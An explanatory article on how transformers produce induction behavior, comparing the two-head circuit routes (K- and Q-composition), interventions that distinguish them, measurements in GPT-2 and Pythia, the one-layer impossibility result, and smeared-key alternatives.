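# Multiple realizability of induction behavior in transformers

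## What is induction behavior, and what would count as a different way of producing it?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Much of what it predicts is based on statistics stored in its weights during training, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but some of it is based only on the current text. When "A B" has occurred once in a text and A appears again, transformers with more than one layer tend to raise the probability of B, whatever A and B are. Researchers call this induction behavior, by analogy with inductive reasoning, because B followed A before and so will probably follow it again. In ordinary prose, for example, it lets a model that has seen an unusual surname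 once complete it from its first token the next time.

Since 2021, the usual explanation of induction behavior has been a small circuit of two attention heads, which may well be right for many models. But induction behavior is defined by a model's outputs, and more than one arrangement of parts could produce the same outputs. Whether several arrangements actually do so in trained models is a question for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. It is also a new case of an old question in the philosophy of science about how functions relate to the mechanisms that carry them out.

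### A block of noise and its repeat

Induction is hard to measure in natural text, because B may follow A for reasons unrelated to their earlier occurrence. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by giving a model a start-of-text marker, then 128 uniformly random tokens, then the same 128 tokens in the same order. Nothing in the weights can help the model predict the first block, but every token in the second block also appeared exactly 128 positions earlier.

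We measure the model's predictions by their loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, in nats. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers often study, has an average loss of 12.61 nats on the first block. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8, so GPT-2 small does worse than uniform guessing, presumably because it was trained on text, not random tokens. On the repeat, its loss falls to 0.21 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 81 percent on the right token.

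Wang turns the drop into one number, the induction gain:

$$G = \bar{L}_{\text{first}} - \bar{L}_{\text{repeat}}$$

Here $\bar{L}_{\text{first}}$ is the average loss per token on the first block, and $\bar{L}_{\text{repeat}}$ is the average on the repeat. Wang averages over 32 prompts, each with its own random block.

| Model | Loss on first block | Loss on repeat | Induction gain |
|---|---|---|---|
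| GPT-2 small | 12.61 | 0.21 | 12.40 |
| GPT-2 medium | 12.60 | 0.20 | 12.40 |
| GPT-2 large | 12.56 | 0.24 | 12.32 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 13.34 | 0.42 | 12.92 |
| Pythia-160m | 24.55 | 7.33 | 17.22 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 12.78 | 0.41 | 12.37 |

The gain alone can be a misleading measure of copying. Pythia-160m has the largest gain in the table, but it is the worst copier. Its loss on the repeat is still 7.33 nats per token, and its gain is large only because its loss on the first block, which is pure noise, is so high. Similarly, when an experiment damages a model, the gain can shrink because copying fails or because the first-block loss has changed.

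The repeated block is also an easy test, since halfway through the repeat a model has dozens of matching tokens in a row to go on. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) repeated only one word. Their prompt was 500 common words in random order, followed by a second copy of one word from the middle of the list, and they averaged the predictions over 5,000 shuffles. The base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9b gave their highest probability to the word that had come next the first time. Llama-3.1-8B barely preferred that word to the others. The base version of Mistral-7B favored another copy of the word it had just read. So induction behavior comes in degrees, and a model that copies a long repeat well might still make little use of a single match.

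### Heads, positions and ablation

Most of the vocabulary for describing what goes on inside comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, with 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. It starts out as an encoding of the token, and every component in every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Before any given layer, the vector at position $i$ is therefore a plain sum:

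$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_c \Delta_c(i)$$

The terms are the token's embedding, a position vector if the model has one, and whatever each earlier component $c$ has written.

Neurons and attention heads both write to the residual stream. Neurons, which are grouped into MLP blocks, work on one position at a time. In a standard transformer, only attention heads move information from one position to another. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each layer.

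A head does two separable jobs. Its QK part, short for query and key, determines where it looks. For a reading position $i$ and an earlier position $j$, the head computes the score

$$\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}$$

where $d_\text{head}$ is the head's internal width (64 in GPT-2 small). It then converts the scores for all available $j$ into attention weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. Its OV part, for output and value, determines what it copies: the head adds $\sum_j a_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ to the stream at position $i$. Since $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are separate matrices, a head can look in exactly the right place and contribute nothing useful. Heads can also build on each other. When an earlier head's output enters a later head's keys, Elhage and colleagues speak of K-composition, and likewise of Q-composition for queries and V-composition for values.

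The products above don't depend on word order, so most models supply positions separately, and how they do this affects which mechanisms they can use. GPT-2 uses learned absolute positions. It adds a trained vector for each position to the stream at the start, where any head can read it or carry it elsewhere. The Pythia models use rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys relative to each other by an amount that depends on the distance between them. This changes attention scores but writes nothing into the stream directly. However, Wang averaged the streams of Pythia models over many random sequences and found a component that varied with position, so rotary models apparently rebuild some position information in the stream. A few models have no position encoding and get order solely from the rule that a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

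To learn what a component such as an attention head contributes, researchers ablate it, which means replacing its output and seeing what gets worse. Replacing the output with zero also removes the head's average contribution, which the later layers adjusted to during training, so the head can look more important than it is. Wang therefore substitutes the average. Researchers can also substitute the head's output on a different input.

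*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) mostly reports a "pattern-preserving" ablation, which runs the model once to save all attention weights, then runs it again with one head's output set to zero and every other head using its saved weights. This isolates the information that the ablated head passed on for copying, but hides any effect it had on where later heads attend. A head that only steers a later head's attention would seem to have almost no effect under this procedure, even though copying might collapse without it.

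### One name, two definitions

The term "induction head" has meant two things, and much confusion about mechanisms starts there.

Elhage and colleagues analyzed small transformers with two layers of attention and no neurons. In the second layer, they found heads that attend to the token after the earlier A and raise its probability. These heads rely on a first-layer head that carries each token's identity one position forward, which lets the later head look for the position after an A. This usage defines induction by a particular mechanism, the two-head induction circuit, which one checks for by reading the weights. But Elhage and colleagues call this circuit the "minimal way" to make an induction head, and they add that some heads match longer stretches of text and that models with positions in the residual stream have a second algorithm available.

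Less than three months later Olsson and colleagues wanted to make claims about models of every size, and reading weights becomes very hard once a model has many layers and neurons. They conceded that the earlier usage had been vague, a label for behaviors and mechanisms that tended to turn up together. They settled on a definition by behavior. An induction head is any head that does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

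- Prefix matching: it attends to the token which induction would suggest comes next.
- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (the logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability).

They score prefix matching by repeating 25 random tokens four times and averaging the attention that falls on the correct earlier positions. They score copying by converting the head's output directly into logits and measuring the share of the total logit increase that goes to the attended token, on a scale from −1 to 1. The scores form a continuum, though a clear group of heads scores far above chance.

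This definition does not refer to any earlier head. Suppose a head in layer 20 of a large model puts 90 percent of its attention on the right token and copies it. Its scores would be the same whether a previous-token head in layer 3 supplied its keys, a dozen heads supplied them jointly, or the match used positions instead of token identities. The scores depend on the head's attention weights and its direct effect on the output, not on how those weights were produced.

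The two definitions largely agree in small attention-only models. Olsson and colleagues computed from the weights how strongly each head prefers keys that carry a matching token from a previous-token head, and in these models the result agreed well with the prefix-matching score. Results about high-scoring heads in a model with billions of parameters are not enough to establish that the two-head circuit exists there too. A high score is a reason to look for the circuit, but it doesn't confirm that the circuit is present.

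Tests on random tokens can also miss part of what a head does. A head may do something more complex on real text and fall back on plain copying when the input has no other structure to use. Olsson and colleagues describe an induction head that helps with translation by attending to the next foreign word to be translated, which its scores on random tokens would not have shown.

Later work often relies on attention alone. The induction score that Bajaj and colleagues use is typical. The prompt is a block of $N = 1{,}000$ tokens and its repeat, and for a given head

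$$I = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. The token at position $N+k$ has its earlier copy at position $k$, and the token after that copy sits at $k+1$. A head that always put all its attention there would score 1.

Without the "+1", the formula picks out duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token and predict nothing about what follows. Some published descriptions are inconsistent on this point. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) first describes its score as attention to tokens identical to the one due next, and a few lines later as attention to each token's own previous occurrence.

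A score of this kind also leaves out the copying half of the definition. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) presents a method for tracing heads back to the training examples that promoted them. The method was worse at finding those examples with a probe that used only the QK part of the head than with one that used the whole head. Results from Bajaj and colleagues may reflect the same problem. Base Llama-3.1-8B has a higher average induction score than base Qwen2.5-7B (0.34 against 0.26), but Qwen, not Llama, predicts the next word after a single match. This mismatch is not conclusive, because the two measurements used different prompts, but it is a good reason not to treat attention scores as a measure of induction behavior.

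### Two terms from philosophy

Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, defines the phenomenon as one cognitive kind or process having, actually or possibly, "more than one relevantly different physical realizer". His example is memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on different structures, the mushroom bodies, in bees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* distinguishes realizability, which requires only that a second mechanism could do the job, from realization, which requires one that does. A hand-built transformer can establish realizability, but only trained models can establish realization. The encyclopedia also discusses degeneracy, a term from biology for structurally different elements that can perform the same function. They may do so within one individual at one time, within one individual at different times, or across individuals.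 The counterparts in transformers are, respectively, two circuits side by side in one model, a circuit that takes over after an ablation or later in training, and two models that have arrived at different solutions.

A category is projectible if findings about some of its members can be generalized to others. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that learning from experience requires distinguishing predicates that project from those that do not (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Nelson Goodman*, 2014). Every emerald examined so far is green. It is also "grue", if that word means green when first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both predicates, but only "green" supports a sensible prediction about emeralds first examined after that date. We can also ask whether "induction head" is projectible. If it is, a discovery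 about some induction heads in GPT-2 small gives reason to expect the same of induction heads in another model.

### Three grades of difference

Polger's definition depends on how we interpret the word "relevantly". If any difference in the weights counted, every training run would realize induction in its own way and the thesis would be trivially true. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI systems, makes the general point that describing a system at a coarser grain means grouping many finer states together, so some multiplicity at the finer level comes with any abstract description.

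Some differences between models should not count as different ways of producing induction behavior. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, changes the model's weights but not its behavior. The numbering of heads within a layer is also arbitrary.

The remaining differences can be sorted using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and its physical implementation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that much of the confusion about whether networks share solutions comes from comparisons that mix these levels. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) similarly divides a single explanation into the "what" (an algorithm that tracks the computation) and the "where"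 (its location in the network). Applied to induction, these distinctions give three grades of difference: location, algorithm and component.

The mildest difference is one of location, where the same algorithm runs in different heads. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m both have 12 layers, but the five highest-scoring induction heads Wang lists for each are in layers 5, 6 and 7 of GPT-2 small and layers 4, 5 and 8 of Pythia-160m. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in the last layer of their small attention-only models, but mostly before the halfway point in models with 24 and 40 layers. If only location differs, a finding about one model applies to another once someone has located the corresponding heads. Redundancy, where several heads in one model do the same job in the same way, is an equally mild difference. However, these lists are based on behavioral scores, so they show where the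 high-scoring heads are but not whether those heads share an algorithm.

Two models use different algorithms if they produce the same outputs through different steps. One could match token identities, as the two-head circuit does. Another could use pointer arithmetic, where it fetches the position of the earlier A, adds one, and attends to the resulting position. Both would produce the same outputs on a repeated random block, but they depend on different information, so an experimenter should be able to tell them apart by replacing that information with the corresponding information from another input.

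How sharply this grade is defined depends on what counts as "the same outputs". Suppose one head matches one previous token and another matches two. If a text contains "X A B", later "Y A C", and now ends in "X A", the one-token head has two candidates for the next token, B and C, while the two-token head has only B. The heads therefore compute different functions. The standard test treats them as equivalent largely because its random blocks seldom contain a case where their outputs differ. When 128 tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, some token occurs more than once in only about one block in seven.

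Ways of producing induction differ most when something other than an attention head does part of the job. In a standard transformer, other components can't do the whole job, because only attention moves information between positions and some head has to bring B forward. But neurons might prepare the match, or an altered architecture might have the one-step shift built in. There is some evidence that neurons take part. Wang ranked the neurons of GPT-2 small by how strongly their outputs line up with what the five induction heads read, then replaced the outputs of the top 1,000 with averages. This removed 19.5 percent of the induction gain, compared with 0.1 percent for random sets of the same size and distribution across layers. In Pythia-160m the figures were 37.1 and 5.1 percent, although the ablation there also considerably worsened prediction on ordinary text.

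A result like that does not show that the neurons are a second mechanism, because they may only keep the stream in a condition that the heads can use. The neurons would count as a difference of component only if they carried out a step that heads carry out elsewhere, such as marking each position with the identity of the token before it. A search confined to attention heads would miss such a case, because it would find the head that copies B but no previous-token head to go with it.

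## How can two attention heads be wired to copy what came next?

A single attention head in a standard transformer can't produce induction behavior. Suppose the text so far is X A B Y A, so the model should predict B. A head at the last position would have to attend to position 3, where B is. Its score for position 3 depends only on the vectors at positions 5 and 3, and in the first layer these encode "A, at position 5" and "B, at position 3". Neither vector includes the fact that A came right before B. Olsson and colleagues give this as the reason an induction head needs information from an earlier head.

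The earlier head can write A's identity at B's position, where it becomes part of the later head's keys, or it can write the location of the first A at the end of the text, where it becomes part of the later head's query. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) breaks both routes down into queries, keys and values.

A toy version lets us put numbers on the two routes. In it, every token and every position has its own vector of length one, all at right angles, so the dot product of two vectors is 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. The stream keeps token identities, positions and the earlier head's output in separate subspaces, and the earlier head puts all its attention where it should. The later head gives a perfect match a score of 6 and everything else 0. Let $e_A$ be the vector for token A and $p_3$ the vector for position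 3.

### Moving the token forward: K-composition

Here the earlier head is a previous-token head. Its query at position $i$ is $p_i$, its keys are the position vectors $p_j$, and its QK matrix gives a high score when $j = i - 1$. Its value is the token's identity. At position 3 it therefore attends to position 2 and writes $e_A$, so that position 3 encodes "B, preceded by A". This happens when the model processes B, whether or not A appears again later.

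When A does come up again, the later head uses $e_A$ as its query. Its key at each position is whatever the previous-token head wrote there, and its value is the token at that position. Only position 3 has A in its key, so the scores for positions 1 to 5 are 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, and the attention on B is

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 4} = \frac{403.4}{407.4} \approx 0.990$$

The head then copies B's identity to the last position, which raises B's logit. Olsson and colleagues point out that B's identity affects only what the head copies, not the attention score.

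In GPT-2, the previous-token head can get $p_i$ from the learned position vectors in the stream. Models with rotary encodings need another way to find the previous token, and Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, describe one. They studied heads in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct that always attend a fixed distance back. Before the rotation, the queries of such a head are almost the same for every token, and so are its keys. The score therefore depends almost entirely on distance:

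$$\text{score}(i,j) = \sum_l A_l \cos\big(\theta_l (i-j) + \varphi_l\big)$$

Each $\theta_l$ is one of the rotation speeds built into the encoding, and the $A_l$ and $\varphi_l$ hardly vary from token to token. If the cosines peak together at $i - j = 1$, the head is a previous-token head. The pattern persisted on randomly generated prompts, as expected if the tokens' content contributes so little. The second step of the route is the same in both kinds of model.

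### Fetching a position: Q-composition

The other route starts with a duplicate-token head. At the last position of X A B Y A, its query is $e_A$, its keys are the token identities, and its values are the position vectors. It attends to the earlier A at position 2 and writes $p_2$ at position 5. The later head uses $p_2$ as its query, and its QK matrix contains a fixed map that turns any $p_j$ into $p_{j+1}$. Its keys are the position vectors and its values are the tokens. The shifted query $p_3$ matches position 3, so the scores are again 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, and B again gets 0.990 of the attention.

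This is pointer arithmetic, and a matrix can add one to a position by applying a rotation. If position $j$ appears in the stream as a point on a circle at angle $\theta j$, the same rotation by $\theta$ moves any position to the next. Olsson and colleagues describe the step in GPT-2 as such a rotation.

The toy version assumes that the duplicate-token head does not attend to the current position, which also contains A. Otherwise the head would average $p_2$ and $p_5$. After the shift, half of the pointer would refer to position 6, which doesn't exist yet. The score for B would then fall to 3, and the attention on B to 0.83. A head can avoid this if its QK matrix also uses position to lower the score for the current token.

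The two routes need position information in different parts of the model. In the K route, only the previous-token head's attention depends on position, so it is enough for positions to affect queries and keys. In the Q route, a head has to copy a position, so positions must be in the stream, where the head's values can include them. Olsson and colleagues trained models that don't add positions to the stream, and conclude that these models couldn't use pointer arithmetic. It is less clear whether rotary models can, because the position information that Wang found in the streams of Pythia models could in principle serve as a pointer.

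### Why V-composition is not enough

An earlier head's output can also enter the later head's values. This changes what the later head copies but not where it attends, and induction needs the earlier head's output to help determine where the later head attends.

Suppose two heads communicate through values only. Information about B can then travel from position 3 to position 5 in two hops, through some middle position $m$. The first hop depends on a score computed from the original vectors at $m$ and 3, and the second on a score computed from the original vectors at 5 and $m$. The product of the two attention weights determines how much of B arrives. Neither score uses the vector at position 2, where the earlier A is, so that vector can affect the weights only through the normalization that makes them sum to one. If the text had been A X B Y A, the two heads would have carried B to the end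 in much the same way, even though X followed A.

V-composition can still supplement one of the other routes, for example by copying a processed version of B instead of just its identity, but something else has to supply the match.

### When A has occurred twice before

The two routes give identical attention on X A B Y A but different attention on X A B Y A C Z A, where A has already been followed by both B and C.

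In the K route, the previous-token head has written $e_A$ at both position 3 and position 6. Each is a perfect match with a score of 6, and the other six positions score 0. B and C together get

$$\frac{2e^6}{2e^6 + 6} \approx 0.993$$

of the attention, half each. In the Q route, the duplicate-token head divides its attention between the earlier A's at positions 2 and 5, so it writes the average of their position vectors, $\tfrac{1}{2}(p_2 + p_5)$. Shifted by one, this becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(p_3 + p_6)$. Its dot product with $p_3$ is only one half, and likewise with $p_6$, so both scores fall to 3 and the total becomes

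$$\frac{2e^3}{2e^3 + 6} \approx 0.870$$

The K route compares the query with each position separately, so a second match doesn't lower the first match's score. The Q route must combine all the matches into one vector. With three earlier A's in an 11-token text, the K route would still put 0.99 of its attention on the tokens that follow them, and the Q route would put 0.73 there.

The gap between the two routes grows in longer texts. At 256 positions, the length of the repeated-block test, a single match needs a score of about 10.1 to get 0.99 of the attention. At that score, if A has occurred twice before, the K route puts over 0.99 of the attention on the two successors, while the Q route puts only about 0.56 there.

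This suggests testing whether a head's attention on the right tokens becomes more diffuse as the number of earlier matches grows. The standard repeated block wouldn't reveal this, since its tokens seldom recur within a block. More diffuse attention would be evidence for pointer arithmetic, but its absence wouldn't be strong evidence against it. A duplicate-token head that strongly preferred the most recent A would write an almost pure $p_5$, and the later head would attend sharply to C. Transformers also rescale the stream before each head reads it, and if that restored the averaged pointer to full length, B and C would get 0.96 of the attention between them in the short text.

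### Interventions that separate the routes

Changing the internal states is more promising, because the two routes store different information in different places. The K route depends on a token identity stored at B's position, and the Q route depends on a position vector stored at the end of the text. An interchange intervention replaces one of these states with the corresponding state from a run on a different text. The predictions for the toy heads on X A B Y A are as follows.

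| Change | K route copies | Q route copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | B | B |
| Replace the earlier A in the text with a new token | No clear choice | No clear choice |
| Swap the position vectors of positions 3 and 4 at the input | Y | Y |
| Swap those vectors only in the later head's keys | B | Y |
| At positions 3 and 4, use the previous-token head's outputs from X B A Y A | Y | B |
| At position 5, use the duplicate-token head's output from X Y A B A | B | Y |
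| Replace A with B in the later head's query only | Y | B |

Editing the text doesn't distinguish the two routes, because both need the earlier A. Swapping position vectors at the input doesn't either. Only one route uses a pointer, but the K route also depends on positions one step earlier, in the previous-token head. After the swap, position 4 carries $p_3$, so the previous-token head at position 4 attends to position 2 and records that Y came after A. The swap therefore has to happen after the previous-token head has run, and affect only the later head.

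The last three rows are the clearest. In X B A Y A, the token before position 4 is A, so inserting the previous-token head's outputs from that text marks Y as the token after A for the K route, but doesn't change the pointer. In X Y A B A, the earlier A is at position 3, so inserting the duplicate-token head's output makes the Q route attend to position 4. The K route doesn't use the pointer.

A real head could use both routes at once. An attention score is a product of two sums, and when Wang multiplies it out, the K-composition and Q-composition terms are added. Suppose each route contributes a score of 3 instead of 6. The total on X A B Y A is still 6, so the head behaves as before. If an experimenter removes either route, the score falls to 3, but B still gets 0.83 of the attention. Ablating the previous-token head would then have a modest effect, and the experimenter could easily conclude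 that the head didn't matter. Inserting its outputs from X B A Y A would be more informative, because the attention would split evenly between B and Y, at about 0.47 each. The interventions can therefore measure how much each route contributes.

They are harder to carry out in a trained model than in the toy one. Several heads may write previous-token information, so replacing one head's output might leave the later head with mostly the original signal. A head in GPT-2 small also compares vectors of only 64 numbers, too few to keep 50,000 tokens or 1,024 positions at right angles to one another, so the matches would be less clean.

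### Which route do trained models use?

For small attention-only models, the evidence favors K-composition. Olsson and colleagues write that every induction head they found in the small models of the earlier framework paper had the required match between the current token and what a previous-token head had written. In a comment published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reports a replication in two-layer models. When his group replaced the previous-token head's attention with perfect attention to the previous token, they recovered 99 percent of the loss difference caused by ablating the head. For the induction head, a simple rule that attends to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65 percent, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10 points. He also found that K-composition dominated the induction head's QK part. The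 previous-token head copied token identities into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix mapped them back, much as in the toy version.

Olsson and colleagues say they have seen evidence of pointer arithmetic in GPT-2. They give no measurements or head numbers with this remark and don't say which size of GPT-2 they mean.

Li and colleagues describe pointer arithmetic in the most detail, but they do not test whether GPT-2 uses it. They aimed to relate it to the contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), a psychological model of how people recall lists of words. In CMR, people store each word together with a slowly drifting context. Recalling a word brings back the context in which they studied it, and that context prompts the next word. Li and colleagues show that retrieving the context has the same form as a duplicate-token head, and that retrieving the next word has the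 same form as an induction head using Q-composition, with context in place of position.

CMR moves to the next word by blending a stored context with the recalled word, whereas a transformer uses a separate operation that shifts by one position. CMR stores word $j$ with the context from just before it, $t_{j-1}$, and on recall it blends that context with the word itself. The result is most similar to $t_j$, the context stored with word $j+1$.

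Li and colleagues measured how attention varies with distance in trained models. They gave GPT-2 small two copies of a shuffled list of 100 common words. Head L5H1 (layer 5, head 1) attended mostly to the word that followed the current word in the first copy, but its scores were also higher for nearby words than for distant ones, and higher for later words than for earlier ones. Across 12 models, CMR curves fit the 20 strongest induction heads with an average error of 0.11, compared with 1.0 for bell curves with the same number of parameters.

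Pointer arithmetic could explain this blur if neighboring positions have similar vectors, because a query for $p_3$ would then partly match $p_2$ and $p_4$. But a previous-token head that puts some weight on the token two places back would also blur the attention, because Y would carry a trace of A. CMR also closely fit a duplicate-token head in GPT-2 small, so a good fit isn't specific to induction heads and is weak evidence about wiring.

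Wang (whose paper dates from August 2026) looks at the weights of GPT-2 small directly. For every pair of components where one could write to the other, he computes a coupling coefficient

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

where $W$ is the matrix with which the earlier component writes, $R$ is the matrix with which the later one reads, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For K-composition between two heads, $W$ is the earlier head's $W_{OV}$ and $R$ is the later head's $W_{QK}$. For Q-composition $R$ is the transpose of $W_{QK}$, and for V-composition it is the later head's $W_{OV}$. The coefficient is high if the earlier head writes in the directions that the later head reads most strongly. For randomly oriented matrices, $C^2$ averages one over the width of the stream, or 1/768 in GPT-2 small.

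The previous-token head L4H11 is the strongest K-composition writer into each of the model's top five induction heads. Wang's method was not given information about which heads were involved in induction, so this is good evidence that training built the connection that the K route requires. The coefficients show which channels are open, but Wang states that they don't show what passes through them on any input, so they are not evidence that the model relies on this connection. When he replaced L4H11's output with its average, the model lost only 1.9 percent of its induction gain, although ablating a 30-head group that includes L4H11 removed nearly all of it.

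Wang's wider survey of head pairs doesn't rule out Q-composition either. He counts a pair as coupled if $C^2$ is at least two standard deviations above chance and as avoidant if it is at least two below. In GPT-2 small, 55 percent of pairs are coupled through K-composition and 61 percent through Q-composition, but only 25 percent through V-composition, where 65 percent are avoidant. At least half of the pairs are avoidant in the V channel in all seven models he mapped, and he leaves the reason as an open question. In Pythia-160m, the K and Q couplings both appear within the first thousand training steps.

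Q-composition can also serve purposes other than pointer arithmetic. To match two tokens instead of one, a head needs to know the token before the current one, and a previous-token head can write that into its query. Olsson and colleagues mention this use of Q-composition in more sophisticated induction heads, in models where pointer arithmetic was impossible. A count of Q-composition couplings is therefore weak evidence about whether heads use pointer arithmetic. It would be more informative to know whether duplicate-token heads are among the strongest Q-composition writers into the five induction heads, but Wang doesn't rank those writers.

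Another of his findings counts somewhat against the simplest form of pointer arithmetic in GPT-2 small. Heads in layers 1 and 2 read the learned position vectors more strongly than chance, while almost all other heads avoid them. The five induction heads are in layers 5 to 7. But this result pools the K, Q and V channels, and individual induction heads could be exceptions or could read position information that earlier layers have re-encoded.

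So the remark about GPT-2 and the result about L4H11 can both be true, because an induction head can add the two routes together, and different heads or different sizes of GPT-2 could use different routes. L4H11 ranks at the top for K-composition, so the K route probably contributes something in GPT-2 small. How much the Q route adds is still unclear, because none of this evidence comes from replacing tokens or pointers inside the model and seeing where the attention goes.

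### Deleting two position-related directions

Wang ran one large intervention on position information. He found the ten strongest directions in the residual stream that many heads read from or write to, and chose the two with the highest ratio of position coupling to token coupling. For Pythia models, he used the position information from the averaged streams. He then removed both directions from the stream before every layer and before the final prediction.

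All six models lost most of their induction gain:

| Model | Induction gain lost | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 |

Deleting two random directions typically removed 3 percent of the gain or less. In GPT-2 small, the gain shrank because the model stopped copying. The loss on the repeated block rose from 0.25 to 11.89 nats, while the loss on the first block hardly changed.

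The last column shows that deleting the two directions also makes the models much worse at predicting ordinary text, which makes the results hard to interpret. A rise of 1.6 nats means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls about fivefold. In the Pythia models it falls by a factor of thousands, and a model that can barely predict ordinary text would probably fail at almost any task. The GPT-2 small and large results are more informative, but even there the two directions matter for much more than induction. They are also not simply the main directions in which position varies, since deleting the top two of those reduced the gain in GPT-2 medium and large by only about 2 percent and barely affected prediction of ordinary text.

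Even a cleaner deletion of this kind wouldn't distinguish the two routes, because without position information, GPT-2's previous-token heads couldn't find the previous token and its duplicate-token heads would have no pointer to fetch. In rotary models, the deletion might also remove part of the shared component that, according to Cheng and colleagues, makes the queries and keys of fixed-distance heads nearly constant. An experimenter would instead have to remove position information only from what the induction heads read in their queries and keys, after the previous-token heads have acted. This would disable pointer arithmetic but leave the match on token identity intact.

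## What can replace the previous-token head?

The previous-token head's only role in the standard circuit is to mark each position with the identity of the token before it. A model that got this information another way could still copy B without the head. Researchers have built several replacements, partly to understand induction and partly to make better language models. Most of these replacements get around a theoretical limit on what one layer can do.

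### The limit on a single layer

A single standard head can't produce induction because B's position contains no trace of A. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove a more general result, which covers a whole layer with any number of heads. Their task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, width $m$ and $p$ bits of precision does this on every text of length $n$, then

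$$h\,m\,p \;\geq\; \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

for some constant $C$. The product of heads, width and precision therefore has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads and a fixed width, and with precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number $i$. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing $i$, and Bob must then name her $i$-th bit. Because the message has to work for every $i$, it must determine her whole string, so it needs at least $k$ bits.

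Alice and Bob now write a text together: $e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 \dots e_k f_k\,?$. The $f$'s are Alice's bits. Bob makes all the $e$'s zero except $e_i$, which is a question mark. The text also ends in a question mark, and the only earlier one comes right before $f_i$, so a model that solves the task outputs $f_i$. Each head's output at the last position is a weighted average, which splits into a part from Alice's tokens and a part from the rest:

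$$\frac{\sum_{\text{Alice}} e^{s_j} v_j + \sum_{\text{rest}} e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_{\text{Alice}} e^{s_j} + \sum_{\text{rest}} e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_j$ and $v_j$ are the score and value for position $j$. Alice knows that the query comes from a question mark, so she can compute her two sums alone. She sends Bob her weighted average and the logarithm of her total weight, which takes on the order of $mp$ bits per head. Bob adds his part, finishes running the model and reads off $f_i$. If $hmp$ were much smaller than $k$, they would have sent fewer bits than the minimum.

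In a one-layer solution, the heads' averages over Alice's tokens would therefore have to encode her entire string, rather than one head picking out one token. A real layer might have room for that. In GPT-2 small, the heads of one layer produce 12 × 64 numbers, or over 12,000 bits at 16-bit precision, while Alice's string in a text of 1,023 tokens has 511 bits. So the theorem doesn't rule out one-layer induction at the lengths GPT-2 handles. But training doesn't seem to produce such solutions, since no induction heads formed in the one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained.

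Alice can compute her sums alone because, in a first layer, the key and value at each position depend only on that position and its token. If the key at $f_i$ also depended on $e_i$, she would need Bob's tokens, and the proof would fail. This assumption no longer holds in a second layer, or when anything else mixes neighboring positions before the heads compare them.

### Mixing neighboring keys

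The simplest replacement changes only the keys. Olsson and colleagues gave each head one additional trainable number, $\alpha$, and replaced its key at position $j$ with a blend of that key and the one before it:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes $\alpha$ into the range from 0 to 1. They call these smeared keys.

We can try this on X A B Y A, with the toy numbers of the previous section, where a perfect match scores 6. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 0, the key at B's position is A's key, and B gets 0.990 of the attention, as it does with a previous-token head. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 0.1, B still gets 0.975. But if it is 0.5, B's position and both A's contain half of A's key, so each scores 3 and B gets only 0.32.

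The blend matters because smearing puts both tokens in the same vector. A previous-token head can write into its own part of the residual stream, which lets the later head read the earlier token without the current one. A smeared-key head cannot do this, so it can single out B's position only if it weights the earlier key more than the current one. Any $\sigma(\alpha)$ below 0.5 would work if the scores were large enough.

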